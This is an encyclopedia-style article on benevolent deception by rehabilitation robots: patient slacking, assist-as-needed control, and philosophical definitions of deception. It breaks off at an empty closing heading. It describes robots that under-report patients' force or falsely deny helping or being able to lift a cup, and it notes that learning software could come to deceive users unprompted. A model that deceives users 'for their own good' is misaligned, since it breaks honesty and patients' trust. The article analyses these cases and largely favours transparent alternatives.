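# Benevolent deception by assistive and rehabilitation robots to encourage user effort

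## Rehabilitation robots and why patient effort matters

Rehabilitation robots are machines that help people practise movement after a stroke, a spinal cord injury or similar damage to the nervous system. Work on the first one, MIT-MANUS, began around 1989. It supported a patient's arm while the patient reached for targets in a simple video game, and most later devices also pair physical help with a game. But people tend to try less hard when a machine does part of the work, and recovery seems to depend on their own effort. Many engineers have therefore built robots that hold back help. A few have gone further and built or proposed robots that mislead patients about how hard they are working, how well they are doing or what the robot can do. This is benevolent deception, which means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief in someone for that person's benefit.

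In an ordinary session, with no deception, a stroke survivor puts a weak hand into FINGER, a robotic exoskeleton that can move the fingers. *Design and preliminary evaluation of the FINGER rehabilitation robot* (Taheri, Rowe and colleagues, 2014) describes a device that curls the index and middle fingers separately, with timing good enough for a game modelled on Guitar Hero. *Variants of active assist robotic therapy* (Farrens, Reinsdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports its use with people more than six months past their stroke. A black plastic divider hides the hand, so the patient watches only the screen, where notes scroll along three strings. The patient bends the index finger to catch notes on the top string, the middle finger for the bottom string, and both fingers for the middle string. A two-hour session includes ten songs and eighteen rounds of a Pong-like game, for a total of 1,060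 cued movements.

The robot guides the finger towards the note only after its sensors detect a push of 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200-gram object. The help increases after each miss and decreases by a quarter of that amount after each hit, so the patient ends up hitting about 80% of the notes. Farrens and colleagues aimed for that rate because patients in an earlier trial of the same robot had reported more motivation at 80% success than at 50%. Without help, their participants' success rates ranged from roughly 10% to 100%. With adjusted help, and a harder game for the strongest players, the group averages ranged from 77% to 90%.

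### Three kinds of robot

FINGER is a rehabilitation robot in the strict sense, because its designers want the training to help patients eventually use their fingers without it.

An assistive robot does a task for its user. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) recalls programming one as a graduate student for a friend with severe cerebral palsy, who wanted help turning the pages of a book. The $100,000 industrial robot could turn the pages, but it had a footprint of 100 square feet and was hopelessly impractical.

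Socially assistive robots coach people through speech, sound and gesture, without physical contact. *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, 2007) tested a wheeled robot that followed stroke patients around a room while they shelved magazines. Using data from a motion sensor on the weak arm, the robot praised patients when the arm had been active and reminded them to use it when it had not. The sensor could not detect whether the hand held anything, and one patient who noticed this fooled the robot for fun by raising an empty hand.

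Matarić and colleagues use "assistive robotics" for the whole family, while *Exploring the Impact of Socially Assistive Robots in Rehabilitation Scenarios*, from 2025, applies "assistive robot" to machines that physically support patients during therapy. Whether there is a reason to withhold help depends on the machine's purpose. If a page-turning robot withholds help, its user can't get on with the book, and straining at the page gains them nothing if their arm will never improve. Patients playing the FINGER game want to regain the use of their hand over the long term. The notes on the screen have no value in themselves, and a note that the robot hits for the patient may not bring recovery any closer. So a therapist has a reason to hold back that the builder of a page-turner lacks.

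The reason to encourage effort depends on how a device is being used, so it can apply to the same device at some times and not at others. For example, someone may train with a powered arm brace in the morning, then wear it in the evening simply to get dinner made.

### Effort, recovery and slacking

According to *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (Balasubramanian, 2026), recovery requires active voluntary participation and a sufficient dose of practice, and these two factors arguably matter most. Practice drives plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise its connections with use. A stroke often damages the corticospinal tract, the bundle of nerve fibres that carries movement commands from the brain to the spinal cord. Reinkensmeyer hypothesises that the brain then has to find by trial and error which surviving fibres still drive the muscles.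 If so, using a motor to move a passive patient's finger contributes little, because the patient has sent no command whose result the brain could register.

Most of the evidence suggests that patient effort matters, though no single piece of it is strong. In *Cortical response characteristics of passive, active, and resistance movements*, an optical brain-imaging study, healthy volunteers showed the most activity in movement-related areas when they moved against resistance, less when they moved freely and least when their limbs were moved for them. Activity in healthy brains is only indirect evidence about recovery in injured ones. More directly, *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* cites a study by Lynch and colleagues in which a machine that continuously moved the patient's limb gave no advantage over low-intensity usual care. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical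 trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than its comparison. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, that did nothing to stop patients from reducing their effort. In the other, the robot moved the wrists of patients who stayed passive.

Balasubramanian also cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a mathematical model to data from a robot-therapy study and found that the patients who eased off more also recovered less. This is a correlation, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the worst-affected patients may both rely on the robot more and have less potential to recover.

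*Effects of Passive Movement on Motor Function and Disability*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that passive movement improved motor function and disability in stroke patients compared with control conditions, contrary to its hypothesis of no effect. The underlying evidence was of low quality, and the comparison was not with active practice. Still, the claim that passive movement is useless now seems too strong, although active movement is probably better.

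Easing off is technically called slacking, which Reinkensmeyer defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement error is small. Slacking is not a choice, though the word suggests laziness. While the robot keeps the finger on course, errors stay small, and the patient's nervous system gradually reduces the force it produces. The effect can be large. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) cites people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled robot than walking with therapists' manual help. Requiring the patient to start each movement does not fully solve the problem, because a patient can push hard enough to trigger the help and then let the robot do the rest.

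Help can also interfere with learning for a reason unrelated to effort. According to the guidance hypothesis, physical guidance changes the task, so the patient learns to move with the robot's forces, which is slightly different from moving alone.

Help can keep patients trying. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Someone who never catches a note will stop playing, and then makes no effort at all. Help also stretches stiff muscles and lets patients feel movements they can't yet make on their own. Balasubramanian expects motivation to rise with help up to a point, then fall as the task becomes boring. How the robot helps may matter as much as how much it helps. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, raises the possibility that results depend on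 whether help follows from the patient's own intention or effort.

### Measuring recovery and motivation

Most trials of arm therapy after stroke report the Fugl-Meyer score, a clinical scale of movement impairment. An examiner asks the patient to make a series of movements and marks each one 0 if the patient cannot do it, 1 if they do it partly and 2 if they do it fully. The arm and hand part has 33 items (*Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials*), so scores range from 0 to 66, with higher scores meaning less impairment. *Long-term electromyography-based virtual reality training for chronic upper-limb motor paralysis after stroke* takes 5.25 points as the smallest change that matters clinically.

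Robotic therapy falls well short of that on average. Balasubramanian cites a meta-analysis by de Iaco and colleagues of 90 randomised trials with about 2,500 patients, in which robotic arm therapy improved the score by about 2 points. The gain did not carry over to practical abilities such as lifting and carrying objects. A small average can hide larger gains for some patients, and Reinkensmeyer estimates that roughly 30% benefit by a clinically significant amount. Even so, anyone who justifies deceiving patients by the recovery it would bring is relying on a treatment with a small average effect.

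Motivation is harder to measure, and researchers mostly ask people about it. The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory is a questionnaire on how a person experienced an activity. In *Design strategies to improve patient motivation during robot-aided rehabilitation*, Colombo, Pisano and colleagues (2007) had stroke patients rate its statements from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The full version has 45 statements on seven subscales, including interest and enjoyment, perceived competence, effort, and pressure or tension. Only the interest and enjoyment subscale counts as a direct measure of intrinsic motivation. Higher perceived competence predicts more intrinsic motivation, and greater pressure or tension predicts less.

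In Farrens and colleagues' study, one group trained with virtual assistance. The robot did not move their fingers. Instead, the software made the game easier by enlarging the displayed movement or relaxing the rules. These patients hit as many notes and balls as the group with physical help, yet they rated their motivation lower on the questionnaire, at 4.97 against 5.57. The gap was widest on the statement that they "couldn't do the activity well", which they rated 3.9 on average, against 2.1 in the other group.

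The ratings, taken after the first session, measure only how patients felt about it, and a patient can enjoy a session in which the robot did most of the lifting.

### Forcing effort in the open

Therapists were already making patients work harder before they began using robots. Constraint-induced movement therapy, for example, restrains the patient's good hand so that they have to use the weak one. *Time to reconcile research findings and clinical practice on upper limb neurorehabilitation* calls it the most widely investigated training approach for the arm.

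The idea came from experiments on monkeys. Taub, Mark and Uswatte (2014), in *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, explain that a monkey stops using a forelimb after surgery removes all feeling from it, even though it can still move the limb. They attribute this to learned nonuse, in which the animal learns not to use the limb in the period after surgery and the habit persists. Restraining the good forelimb got monkeys to use the other one again, sometimes after years of nonuse. Training in small steps also worked.

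The standard version for people lasts two weeks. The patient wears a padded mitt on the good hand for 90% of waking hours and practises everyday tasks with the weak hand for up to six hours a day, while a therapist encourages and corrects but gives no physical help. Steven Wolf and colleagues tested it in the EXCITE trial, reported in *Effect of constraint-induced movement therapy on upper extremity function* (2006). Their patients had had a first stroke three to nine months earlier and could still extend the wrist, thumb and two fingers by at least 10 degrees. According to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine, the treated group improved 34% more than the usual-care group on timed arm tasks. Reinkensmeyer thinks the mitt is based on the same premise that guides robot design, that people will reduce their effort if they can.

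The mitt is physically coercive, but nothing about it is hidden. *Effects of a Distributed Form of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy for Clinical Application* (dos Anjos, Bowman and Morris, 2025) describes a contract between patient, caregiver and therapist that sets out when the mitt comes off, such as for handling hot liquids, climbing stairs or driving. Patients also hear how and why the therapy is supposed to work. *Constraint-induced movement therapy reduced shoulder pain and improved function* (Sefastsson, Brändström and colleagues, 2025) followed 221 patients at a Swedish clinic, each of whom signed a written agreement that listed the exceptions.

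The restraint may not be the important part of the therapy. Taub and colleagues, who developed it, say that patients have done as well with a fingerless glove that merely reminded them not to use the good hand. Techniques for carrying the gains into daily life did make a large difference. These were the contract, a home diary, practice assignments and joint problem-solving. In a four-group experiment, patients who received these techniques gained 2.4 times as much in everyday arm use as patients who did not. Much of the benefit therefore came from things patients had to understand and do themselves.

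Robots can get patients to make an effort in other ways, some much harder to notice than a mitt. The most common is to withhold help, as FINGER does when it waits for a push and weakens its support after each hit. Another is to alter what the patient sees. This feedback can be truthful, as in Colombo and colleagues' display, where the score rose only while the patient moved voluntarily, not while the robot did the moving. Other designers have shown patients a force, movement or score that differs from the one the machine measured. A robot that talks can also make false statements, such as praising a wrong answer or claiming that it cannot do something it can.

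## What counts as deception and what is only withholding help

Patients may push harder because a robot has weakened its support, or because a screen shows less force than they are exerting. Patients who trust the screen have a false belief about their own strength, while those who haven't noticed the weaker support may have no belief about it.

### Lying, deceiving and staying silent

Lying has a narrower definition than deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards a made-up hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding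 there. The prisoner has lied to the guards but has not deceived them about where the comrade is. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

People can deceive without saying anything, but only if someone acquires a false belief or keeps one that they would otherwise have been more likely to lose. They can pack a bag so that a thief thinks they are leaving on holiday, or wear a wedding ring when they are unmarried. They can also deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose a therapist tells someone training with the FINGER robot, "You hit 80% of the notes today", and leaves out how much the robot helped. The figure is correct, but the patient may conclude that they could do as well alone. If they do, and the therapist wanted them to, the therapist has deceived them without lying.

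Many philosophers also require an intention to cause or sustain the false belief. On this view, a therapist who misreads a chart and gives a patient the wrong score has misled the patient but not deceived them. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan disagree. Their definition covers both unintended deception and allowing someone to go on without a true belief. By that standard, a therapist deceives patients about every relevant fact they don't know and she doesn't mention, which makes the word too broad to be very useful. Mahon suggests narrowing it by separating ignorance from error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Hiding part of a newspaper so that a reader won't learn about a distant earthquake keeps them ignorant of it without giving them a false belief.

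Nondisclosure means not stating a fact, and it usually leaves people uninformed rather than misled. Withholding help changes the force on the patient's arm, and it need not involve nondisclosure, because the robot can tell the patient exactly what it is doing.

The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. In his example, a tax adviser knows of an exemption but doesn't mention it, so her client wrongly believes there is no more money to save. Mahon, reviewing *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the obligation doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The adviser should have spoken, but she may just have wanted to avoid the extra paperwork. Lerman (1990), in *Lying to Clients*, also treats intent as decisive when a lawyer withholds information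 from a client.

It seems best to count silence as deception only when someone means it to create a false belief or leave one in place, and the other person had good reason to expect the truth. If intent were enough, anyone who let a stranger's mistake pass for their own convenience would count as a deceiver. Patients can reasonably expect more candour from a therapist than from a stranger, just as clients can from a tax adviser.

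In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis allows that silence may be a lie when people can construe it as communication. Mahon cites a 1987 Californian case in which a prospective juror kept his hand down in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. A rehabilitation robot with a lamp that shows when it is helping could deceive in a similar way. If the designers turn off the lamp but leave the motor running, the dark lamp is a false statement that the robot isn't helping.

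### Benevolent deception in computing and robotics

A deception is benevolent because of its motive. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, describe it as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They thought researchers had concentrated on eradicating malicious deception and ignored deception's positive uses. Adar believes he coined the term, according to Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*. But Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* traces it to medicine, where people have long debated whether doctors should soften or omit parts of a diagnosis.

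Adar collects a broad range of examples of benevolent deception. In one, from the 1960s, the hardware of the first electronic telephone networks sometimes misdialled, and engineers let the system connect the call to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed that the mistake was theirs. The telephone company kept its reputation for reliability, while callers gained little beyond being able to redial at once. With patients, it is more useful to call deception benevolent only when the deceiver acts for the benefit of the person deceived, whether or not others also gain.

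One of Adar's examples does meet the stricter standard. He described to Vice an arm rehabilitation robot that reports a movement of 10 degrees as 9. The patient remembers reaching 10 the day before, so they try harder and get to 11. Pacific Standard compares rehabilitation robots that under-report force with a personal trainer who covers the treadmill display so that a runner can't see her speed. The trainer is only withholding information, though the article treats both as deceit. The runner can see that the display is covered, so she knows that she doesn't know her speed. The trainer would be deceiving her if they told her she was running at 9 kilometres an hour when she was running at 11.

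In robotics, Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin made the intended beneficiary part of a classification. Shim and Arkin, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), proposed a way to sort deceptive robots, which has three dimensions:

- whether the robot deceives a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot
- whether the deception serves the robot's own ends or benefits the one it deceives
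- whether the robot deceives through its physical form, such as camouflage, or through its behaviour

Two options on each of the three dimensions make eight types of deception. For example, a therapy robot that shows patients less force than they exert deceives humans, for their own benefit, through its behaviour. In *Robot Deception*, Shim credits the distinction between "self-oriented" and "other-oriented" deception to the psychologist Bella DePaulo, who had earlier applied it to people.

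Shim's later work also borrows Bell and Whaley's distinction between hiding the truth and showing something false. A humanoid robot that would normally hold up three fingers can hide the number by keeping its hand down, or show a false one by holding up two. Shim counts both as deceptive, the first by omission. But someone who sees no raised hand may simply not know the number. If hiding information were always deception, a robot that reduced its support without saying so would be deceptive whatever the patient believed or had reason to expect. Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error avoids that result.

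### Danaher's three types

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, classifies robot deception by what it is about. Under his definition, a robot deceives if it uses a signal in a way that violates the normal expectations for that signal, and doing so serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The signal can be a sentence or a humanlike cue such as a glance. The definition does not require a robot to have beliefs or intentions, since whether robots have them is part of the dispute.

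Danaher distinguishes three types of robotic deception. The Debrief's *Robotic Deception Researcher Investigates How Humans Handle Being Lied To by AI* describes a scenario for each, taken from a survey of almost 500 people.

- External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot. In the survey's scenario, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will soon be home.
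- Superficial-state deception suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. A robot that has been moving furniture complains of pain it doesn't feel.
- Hidden-state deception conceals a capacity or activity that the robot has. A cleaning robot secretly films a visitor.

Danaher built his three-way division from concerns that others had raised. Sherry Turkle had objected to robots that simulate feelings. Margot Kaminski and colleagues had described a robot that averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger then discussed such cases as "dishonest anthropomorphism". Danaher thinks this term conflates two things, because a robot can pretend to see without hiding a camera, or the reverse.

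He also argues that superficial-state deception is usually not deception. People judge one another's feelings from behaviour because they can't observe other minds directly, and Danaher thinks they should judge robots by the same evidence. A robot that consistently behaves as if it cares about someone is therefore not deceiving them merely because it is a robot. Its signals are deceptive only if they conflict with its other behaviour.

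Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, take the opposite view and call social robots "fundamentally deceptive". For example, a robot may hold a person's gaze so that they feel it is paying attention when it is only tracking their face. If this view is right, a coaching robot that smiles at its patients deceives them, even if it reports their progress accurately.

This dispute hardly affects whether a false force reading is deceptive. It matters more for a robot that claims to be tired so that the patient will do the lifting. Even by Danaher's test, that claim looks deceptive if the robot then works all afternoon without slowing down.

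### Six cases

The same conditions give different verdicts on six ways of getting someone to do more for themselves.

| Case | Is it deception? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A parent promises to hold a child's bicycle, then silently lets go | Yes | The child still believes the parent is holding on, the parent wants them to believe it, and the promise gave them reason to expect a warning |
| A robot reduces its support unannounced | Not in itself | The patient may have no belief about the level of support, and nobody may intend a false one |
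| A patient knows that help varies, but not when | No | The patient doesn't know the current level of help, and knows that they don't |
| A patient asks a robot that is helping, "Are you helping me now?", and it answers no | Yes, if the patient believes it | The answer is a lie that conceals what the robot is doing |
| A screen shows 10 newtons when the patient exerts 14 | Yes, if the patient takes the number as a measurement | The designers want the patient to believe a false figure |
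| A robot that could lift a cup says it cannot | Yes, if the patient believes it | The statement conceals a capacity that the robot has |

In the bicycle case, parents who promise to hold on are lying if they never mean to do it. If they do mean it, but let go when they see the child riding well, they haven't lied, but by staying silent they sustain a false belief that they created. Had they promised to hold on only until the child was steady, they could have let go without a word and still kept their promise.

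A patient who knows that the robot's help varies may still guess wrongly about whether it is helping with a particular movement. This isn't deception, because nobody has given them evidence for the wrong guess. But if the patient asks whether the robot is helping and it answers "no" while its motor is running, it deceives them by giving them false evidence, even though they know that its help varies. Designers who want to keep the timing secret could have the robot reply, "I won't tell you during the exercise."

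Patients might also agree in advance to authorised deception, in which some answers or readings will be false but they do not know which. Adar told Vice that people who ask for a deception know they are being lied to, though they may choose to play along. However, someone who knows only that a few of today's readings will be wrong can still believe one of them. The agreement may make the deception easier to justify, but the patient still ends up with a false belief that somebody intended.

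Because the screen gives a unit, "10 newtons" is a claim about force, and it understates the patient's effort by more than a quarter. A display that showed "effort: 10" on a scale invented for the game would make no such claim, although designers could still use it to mislead patients about their progress. Virtual assistance that enlarges the displayed movement is similar, since few people who play a Pong-like game assume that the paddle moves exactly as far as their finger. It deceives only if the designers or therapists mean patients to take the paddle's range as their own.

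In Danaher's terms, the false force reading is external-state deception, because the force comes from the patient's arm, which is outside the robot. The robots that deny helping or being able to lift the cup use hidden-state deception. This kind of deception requires a signal, so a robot that leaves the cup on the table and never mentions its abilities has concealed nothing in Danaher's sense, unless something else about its behaviour suggests that it can't lift things.

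The robot's "I can't lift it" might be innocent if the patient hears it as "I'm not going to", much as a pupil understands a teacher who says she can't do their homework for them. Mahon discusses a similar case, in which a servant tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" and both understand this to mean that she does not want company. The servant isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the visitor to take the words literally. But patients often don't know what a robot can lift, so designers have little reason to assume that they will hear "I can't" that way. The robot could instead say "I'd like you to try", which would get the patient to lift the cup without the misunderstanding.

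### Whose intention counts

FINGER adjusts its help according to pushes, hits and misses. That rule doesn't refer to the patient's beliefs, so the robot can hardly intend to deceive anyone. Danaher points out that even the simplest algorithm has a goal, in the sense of an output it "aims" to produce. He thinks the more important question is whose goal it really is, which he calls the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send.

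With most rehabilitation robots, the deceiver is a designer, a therapist or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for lies told through an intermediary that is not a person, as when someone enters false answers at a cash machine. People can also lie to a general audience, for example in a magazine advertisement. An engineer who programs a robot to say "I can't lift that" can therefore lie to patients she will never meet.

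The manufacturer and the therapist may have different intentions. If the manufacturer secretly sets the screen to under-report force, a therapist who reads out the numbers in good faith passes on a false figure, but it is the manufacturer who is deceiving the patient. A therapist can also deceive a patient when the robot's readings are accurate, for example by saying that the robot is switched off when it is on.

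The case is harder to classify when a therapist assures the patient that the display is accurate without knowing whether it is. Carson offers a definition under which deceivers need not believe that what they convey is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Mahon illustrates it with a man who convinces someone that a dangerous bridge is safe, though he knows nothing about its condition. By that definition, the therapist deceives the patient if the display is wrong. This seems the right standard for a clinic, where patients rely on staff to know their equipment.

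The intention to deceive can also form after the false belief does. If a faulty sensor shows 10 newtons when the true force is 14 and nobody knows, nobody is deceiving the patient. But if the manufacturer discovers the fault, notices that patients are working harder because of it, and decides not to fix it, the company is then deliberately sustaining a false belief that it did not intend to create.

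Software that learns from its results could make this more common. A program that adjusts its display to get the most effort out of each patient might begin to under-report force even though no one chose that method. Danaher expects that sophisticated robots could learn to deceive as a means to some other goal, and his definition would count this as deception by the robot. If a definition requires someone to intend a false belief, it is less clear that anyone has deceived the patient until a person notices what the program is doing and lets it continue.

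### When assist-as-needed control deceives

Assist-as-needed control gives only as much physical help as a movement requires, and reduces it as the patient does more. It is not deceptive in itself, because it doesn't depend on a false belief. A therapist could explain the FINGER robot's rule to a patient, and the robot would still reduce its support after each hit. Patients ease off automatically rather than because they have decided to trust the robot, so a designer doesn't need to make them distrust it.

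If patients push harder because they believe a display that under-reports their force, the display works through their false belief. Its designers can't dismiss that belief as a side effect of encouraging effort. When a robot reduces its support, a patient may also come to believe that nothing has changed, but reducing support works without that belief.

If designers explain the rule, patients might exploit it, like the one who fooled the coaching robot with an empty hand. This may give designers a reason to leave out some details, but not to say anything false.

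A therapist's words to the patient can make the same robot part of a deception. "It will hold your arm the whole time" is false if the support will fade. "You did that all by yourself" is false if the motor was helping, and in that case the patient is misled about help they didn't notice rather than help the robot withheld.

Silence is riskier when a patient misreads their results. A robot that adjusts its help to keep success near 80% can produce the same score week after week while the patient's hand improves. A patient who doesn't know about the adjustment could easily conclude that they aren't improving. A therapist who notices this misunderstanding and says nothing, hoping that disappointment will make the patient try harder, is deceiving them, even though the score is accurate. The therapist could prevent the misunderstanding by explaining at the first session that the robot will help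 less as the patient does more, so the score alone won't show how much they have improved.

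## How assist-as-needed robots withhold help

A rehabilitation robot can't directly measure how much help a patient needs. It can measure the error in a movement, but a small error may mean either that the patient is moving well or that the motor is doing most of the work. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, used a model of how people adjust to an unfamiliar force to work out how quickly a robot should reduce its help.

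### Two forces that fade

In the model, a person updates the force of a movement from one repetition to the next:

next force = forgetting factor × last force + correction × last error

The correction makes people push harder after a movement that fell short. The forgetting factor, which represents slacking, is a number below 1 that multiplies the previous force at each repetition, so the force fades unless errors renew it. Emken and colleagues had earlier found an average factor of 0.76 in people walking against a robot's push. With that factor, someone who stopped making errors would lose about a quarter of the remaining added force at every step. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, a 2013 review, explains such adaptation as a trade-off between error and effort, in which the nervous system sheds any force it doesn't need to correct errors.

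The robot also has two aims, to keep the person's errors small and to use little force. Emken and colleagues combined them into a single cost, the squared error on the next step plus the robot's squared force multiplied by a weight, λ. To keep this cost as low as possible, the robot has to predict the next error from the model of the person. The solution is a rule of the same form as the person's, with its own forgetting factor:

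robot's factor = person's factor ÷ (1 + λK²)

K is the stiffness of the leg, the force needed to shift it by a centimetre. Whenever λ is above zero, the robot's factor is smaller than the person's, so the robot's force fades faster. With the paper's values (K = 3 newtons per centimetre and λ = 0.1), a factor of 0.76 for the person gives a factor of 0.4 for the robot.

Choosing λ takes judgement, because the mathematics doesn't determine its value. In simulations, smaller values made the robot react so strongly to errors that it never reduced its help, while larger values let people make big errors.

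### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not data from a patient. Suppose a movement needs 10 newtons. The patient supplies *h* and the robot supplies *r*, so the error is 10 − *h* − *r*. After each repetition, both forces change:

next *h* = 0.99*h* + 0.3 × error

next *r* = 0.90*r* + 0.3 × error

The patient therefore keeps 99% of the old force each time and the robot keeps 90%. If both start from zero, the forces develop like this:

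| Repetition | Patient (N) | Robot (N) | Error (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

At first the robot and the patient contribute about equally. The robot's help peaks at the fourth repetition, then declines as the patient takes over.

The forces settle when each correction exactly replaces what fades. Per repetition, the patient's force *h* fades by 0.01*h* and the robot's force *r* by 0.1*r*. Both corrections equal 0.3 × error, so *h* settles at 30 times the error and *r* at 3 times the error. These two forces and the error add up to 10 newtons, so the error is about 0.29, the patient's force 8.8 and the robot's 0.9.

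Swapping the factors also swaps the shares, so the patient now settles at 0.9 newtons and the robot at 8.8. The error is still 0.29, so someone who watched only the movement couldn't tell a patient who was working hard from one whose robot supplied most of the force.

Fading faster isn't enough on its own, because the strength of the correction also matters. If the patient's correction were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the patient and robot would share the load equally, even with the original factors.

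### The treadmill experiment

Emken and colleagues tested their rule on ten healthy adults walking on a treadmill. A robot attached to the lower leg pushed the leg upward during every forward swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. This "virtual impairment" made people step too high, but over tens of steps they learned to counteract it. When the push suddenly stopped, they stepped too low, and the size of this after-effect showed how much they had learned.

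The robot then repeated the push but helped by cancelling part of it. With help, people's first steps were much closer to normal, and the help shrank as they learned. It never reached zero, because the rule itself leaves a little help in place, as in the worked example, and because the robot kept reacting to ordinary variation between steps. In a second version, the robot largely disregarded errors within each person's normal range, which averaged about 4 centimetres either way. The help then faded out completely, returning briefly when a step strayed. The after-effects did not differ significantly from those of unaided practice.

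For four of the ten people, the researchers deliberately set the robot's forgetting factor too high, at 0.90, above the human average of 0.76. The robot still reduced its force when errors were small, but too slowly. It cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for the four people. Their after-effects were significantly smaller than after unaided practice, so they had walked well without learning much.

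The group had only four people, and forgetting factors vary widely (the standard deviation in the earlier sample was 0.21), so someone with an unusually high factor might still have faded more slowly than the robot. It is also unclear how far the result applies to patients. Healthy people adapt to a push within minutes, while rehabilitation takes months, and Emken and colleagues leave open whether the same equation describes both. They also warn that gradual help may slow learning, because people face the full difficulty late. They suggest that enlarging errors may teach faster than reducing them when mistakes are neither dangerous nor discouraging.

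Parodi, Viola and colleagues, in *Rehabilitation as a game*, reach a similar conclusion through game theory. They treat patient and robot as two players, each trying to complete the movement with little effort. The players settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. To reduce slacking, the robot has to be "lazier" than the patient, meaning that its controller penalises its own force more heavily. In a demonstration with a healthy person, the "lazy" setting produced smaller robot forces and more irregular, curved movements than the "generous" one. Parodi and colleagues describe slacking as the person's optimal response to a helpful partner. If so, asking patients to try harder may have little effect unless the robot's settings also change.

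### An arm robot that took over

In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) saw a robot take over from stroke patients in the same way. Their robot, Pneu-WREX, is an air-powered arm exoskeleton. Its controller uses tracking errors to learn how much force the arm lacks near each point on a grid covering the space in front of the patient. A patient who can hold a hand at waist height but not at shoulder height would therefore get most of the help higher up. A decay term reduces the learned force when errors are small.

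To choose the rate of decay, the researchers told pilot participants to stay passive and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target. They then used a lower rate, so the robot withheld some help but would still move a passive patient's arm to the target.

Eleven people with long-standing arm impairment after a stroke followed a cursor back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 centimetres apart. They did this with and without the decay term, and were told to follow the cursor actively throughout. Without decay, the support gradually rose until the robot carried nearly the full weight of the arm, whether the impairment was mild or severe. With decay, the support settled at a level that depended on the impairment, so less impaired patients did more of the lifting themselves. Tracking was slightly worse with decay, but the average error stayed under 2 centimetres.

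A controller without decay effectively has a forgetting factor of 1. In the worked example, the patient's force would then halve about every 140 repetitions until the robot supplied all 10 newtons.

In another condition, patients let their arms go limp for the first five movements and then joined in. The robot then reduced its support with decay, but without decay the support stayed high, even though the patients had just been told to take an active part. Laziness does not easily explain this, and it fits Reinkensmeyer's description of slacking as automatic.

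Slacking doesn't show up in every patient. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, a 2016 study, followed two patients through five assisted trials. The robot's help levelled off after a start-up phase and did not rise within or between trials, whereas it should have risen if the patients had been easing off. But the patients kept up the size and speed of the movement unaided, so the robot helped only with smoothness. A study of two people also can't show how common slacking is.

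### Distraction and sound

Patients also ease off when their attention is elsewhere. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, using Pneu-WREX with the decay term switched on. Fourteen stroke survivors followed a moving target with their weak left arm, and the analysis included 13. Each task lasted two minutes. In some, symbols appeared in the bottom corners of the screen, and patients had to click a mouse with the other hand when they saw certain ones. In others, a beep repeated faster as the tracking error grew. In a final task, patients relaxed the arm completely so that the researchers could measure its weight.

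Without distraction or sound, patients held up about half the weight of the arm and the robot carried the rest. When distracting symbols appeared, the robot's share rose by about a quarter of the arm's weight, which meant the patients had halved their effort. Their vertical tracking error doubled.

Adding the beep brought both measures nearly back to their starting levels. Patients still attended to the symbols, clicking correctly 63% of the time with the beep and 65% without it. The beep also increased effort when there was no distraction, but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

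Distraction had no significant effect on 13 healthy young adults, or on five stroke survivors who used their unimpaired arm. Secoli and colleagues think that moving a weak arm takes more attention, which makes slacking more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the five stroke survivors was inconclusive. The robot also gave the stronger arms almost no help to begin with, so participants had little reason to rely on it.

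These results show an effect on effort in a single session, not on recovery. Secoli and colleagues note that patients might come to depend on the beep, which they won't have when they reach for a cup at home. Even so, the experiment offers an alternative to both withholding help and misleading patients, since patients did more of the lifting when the beep accurately signaled how far off they were.

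### Holding success at 80%

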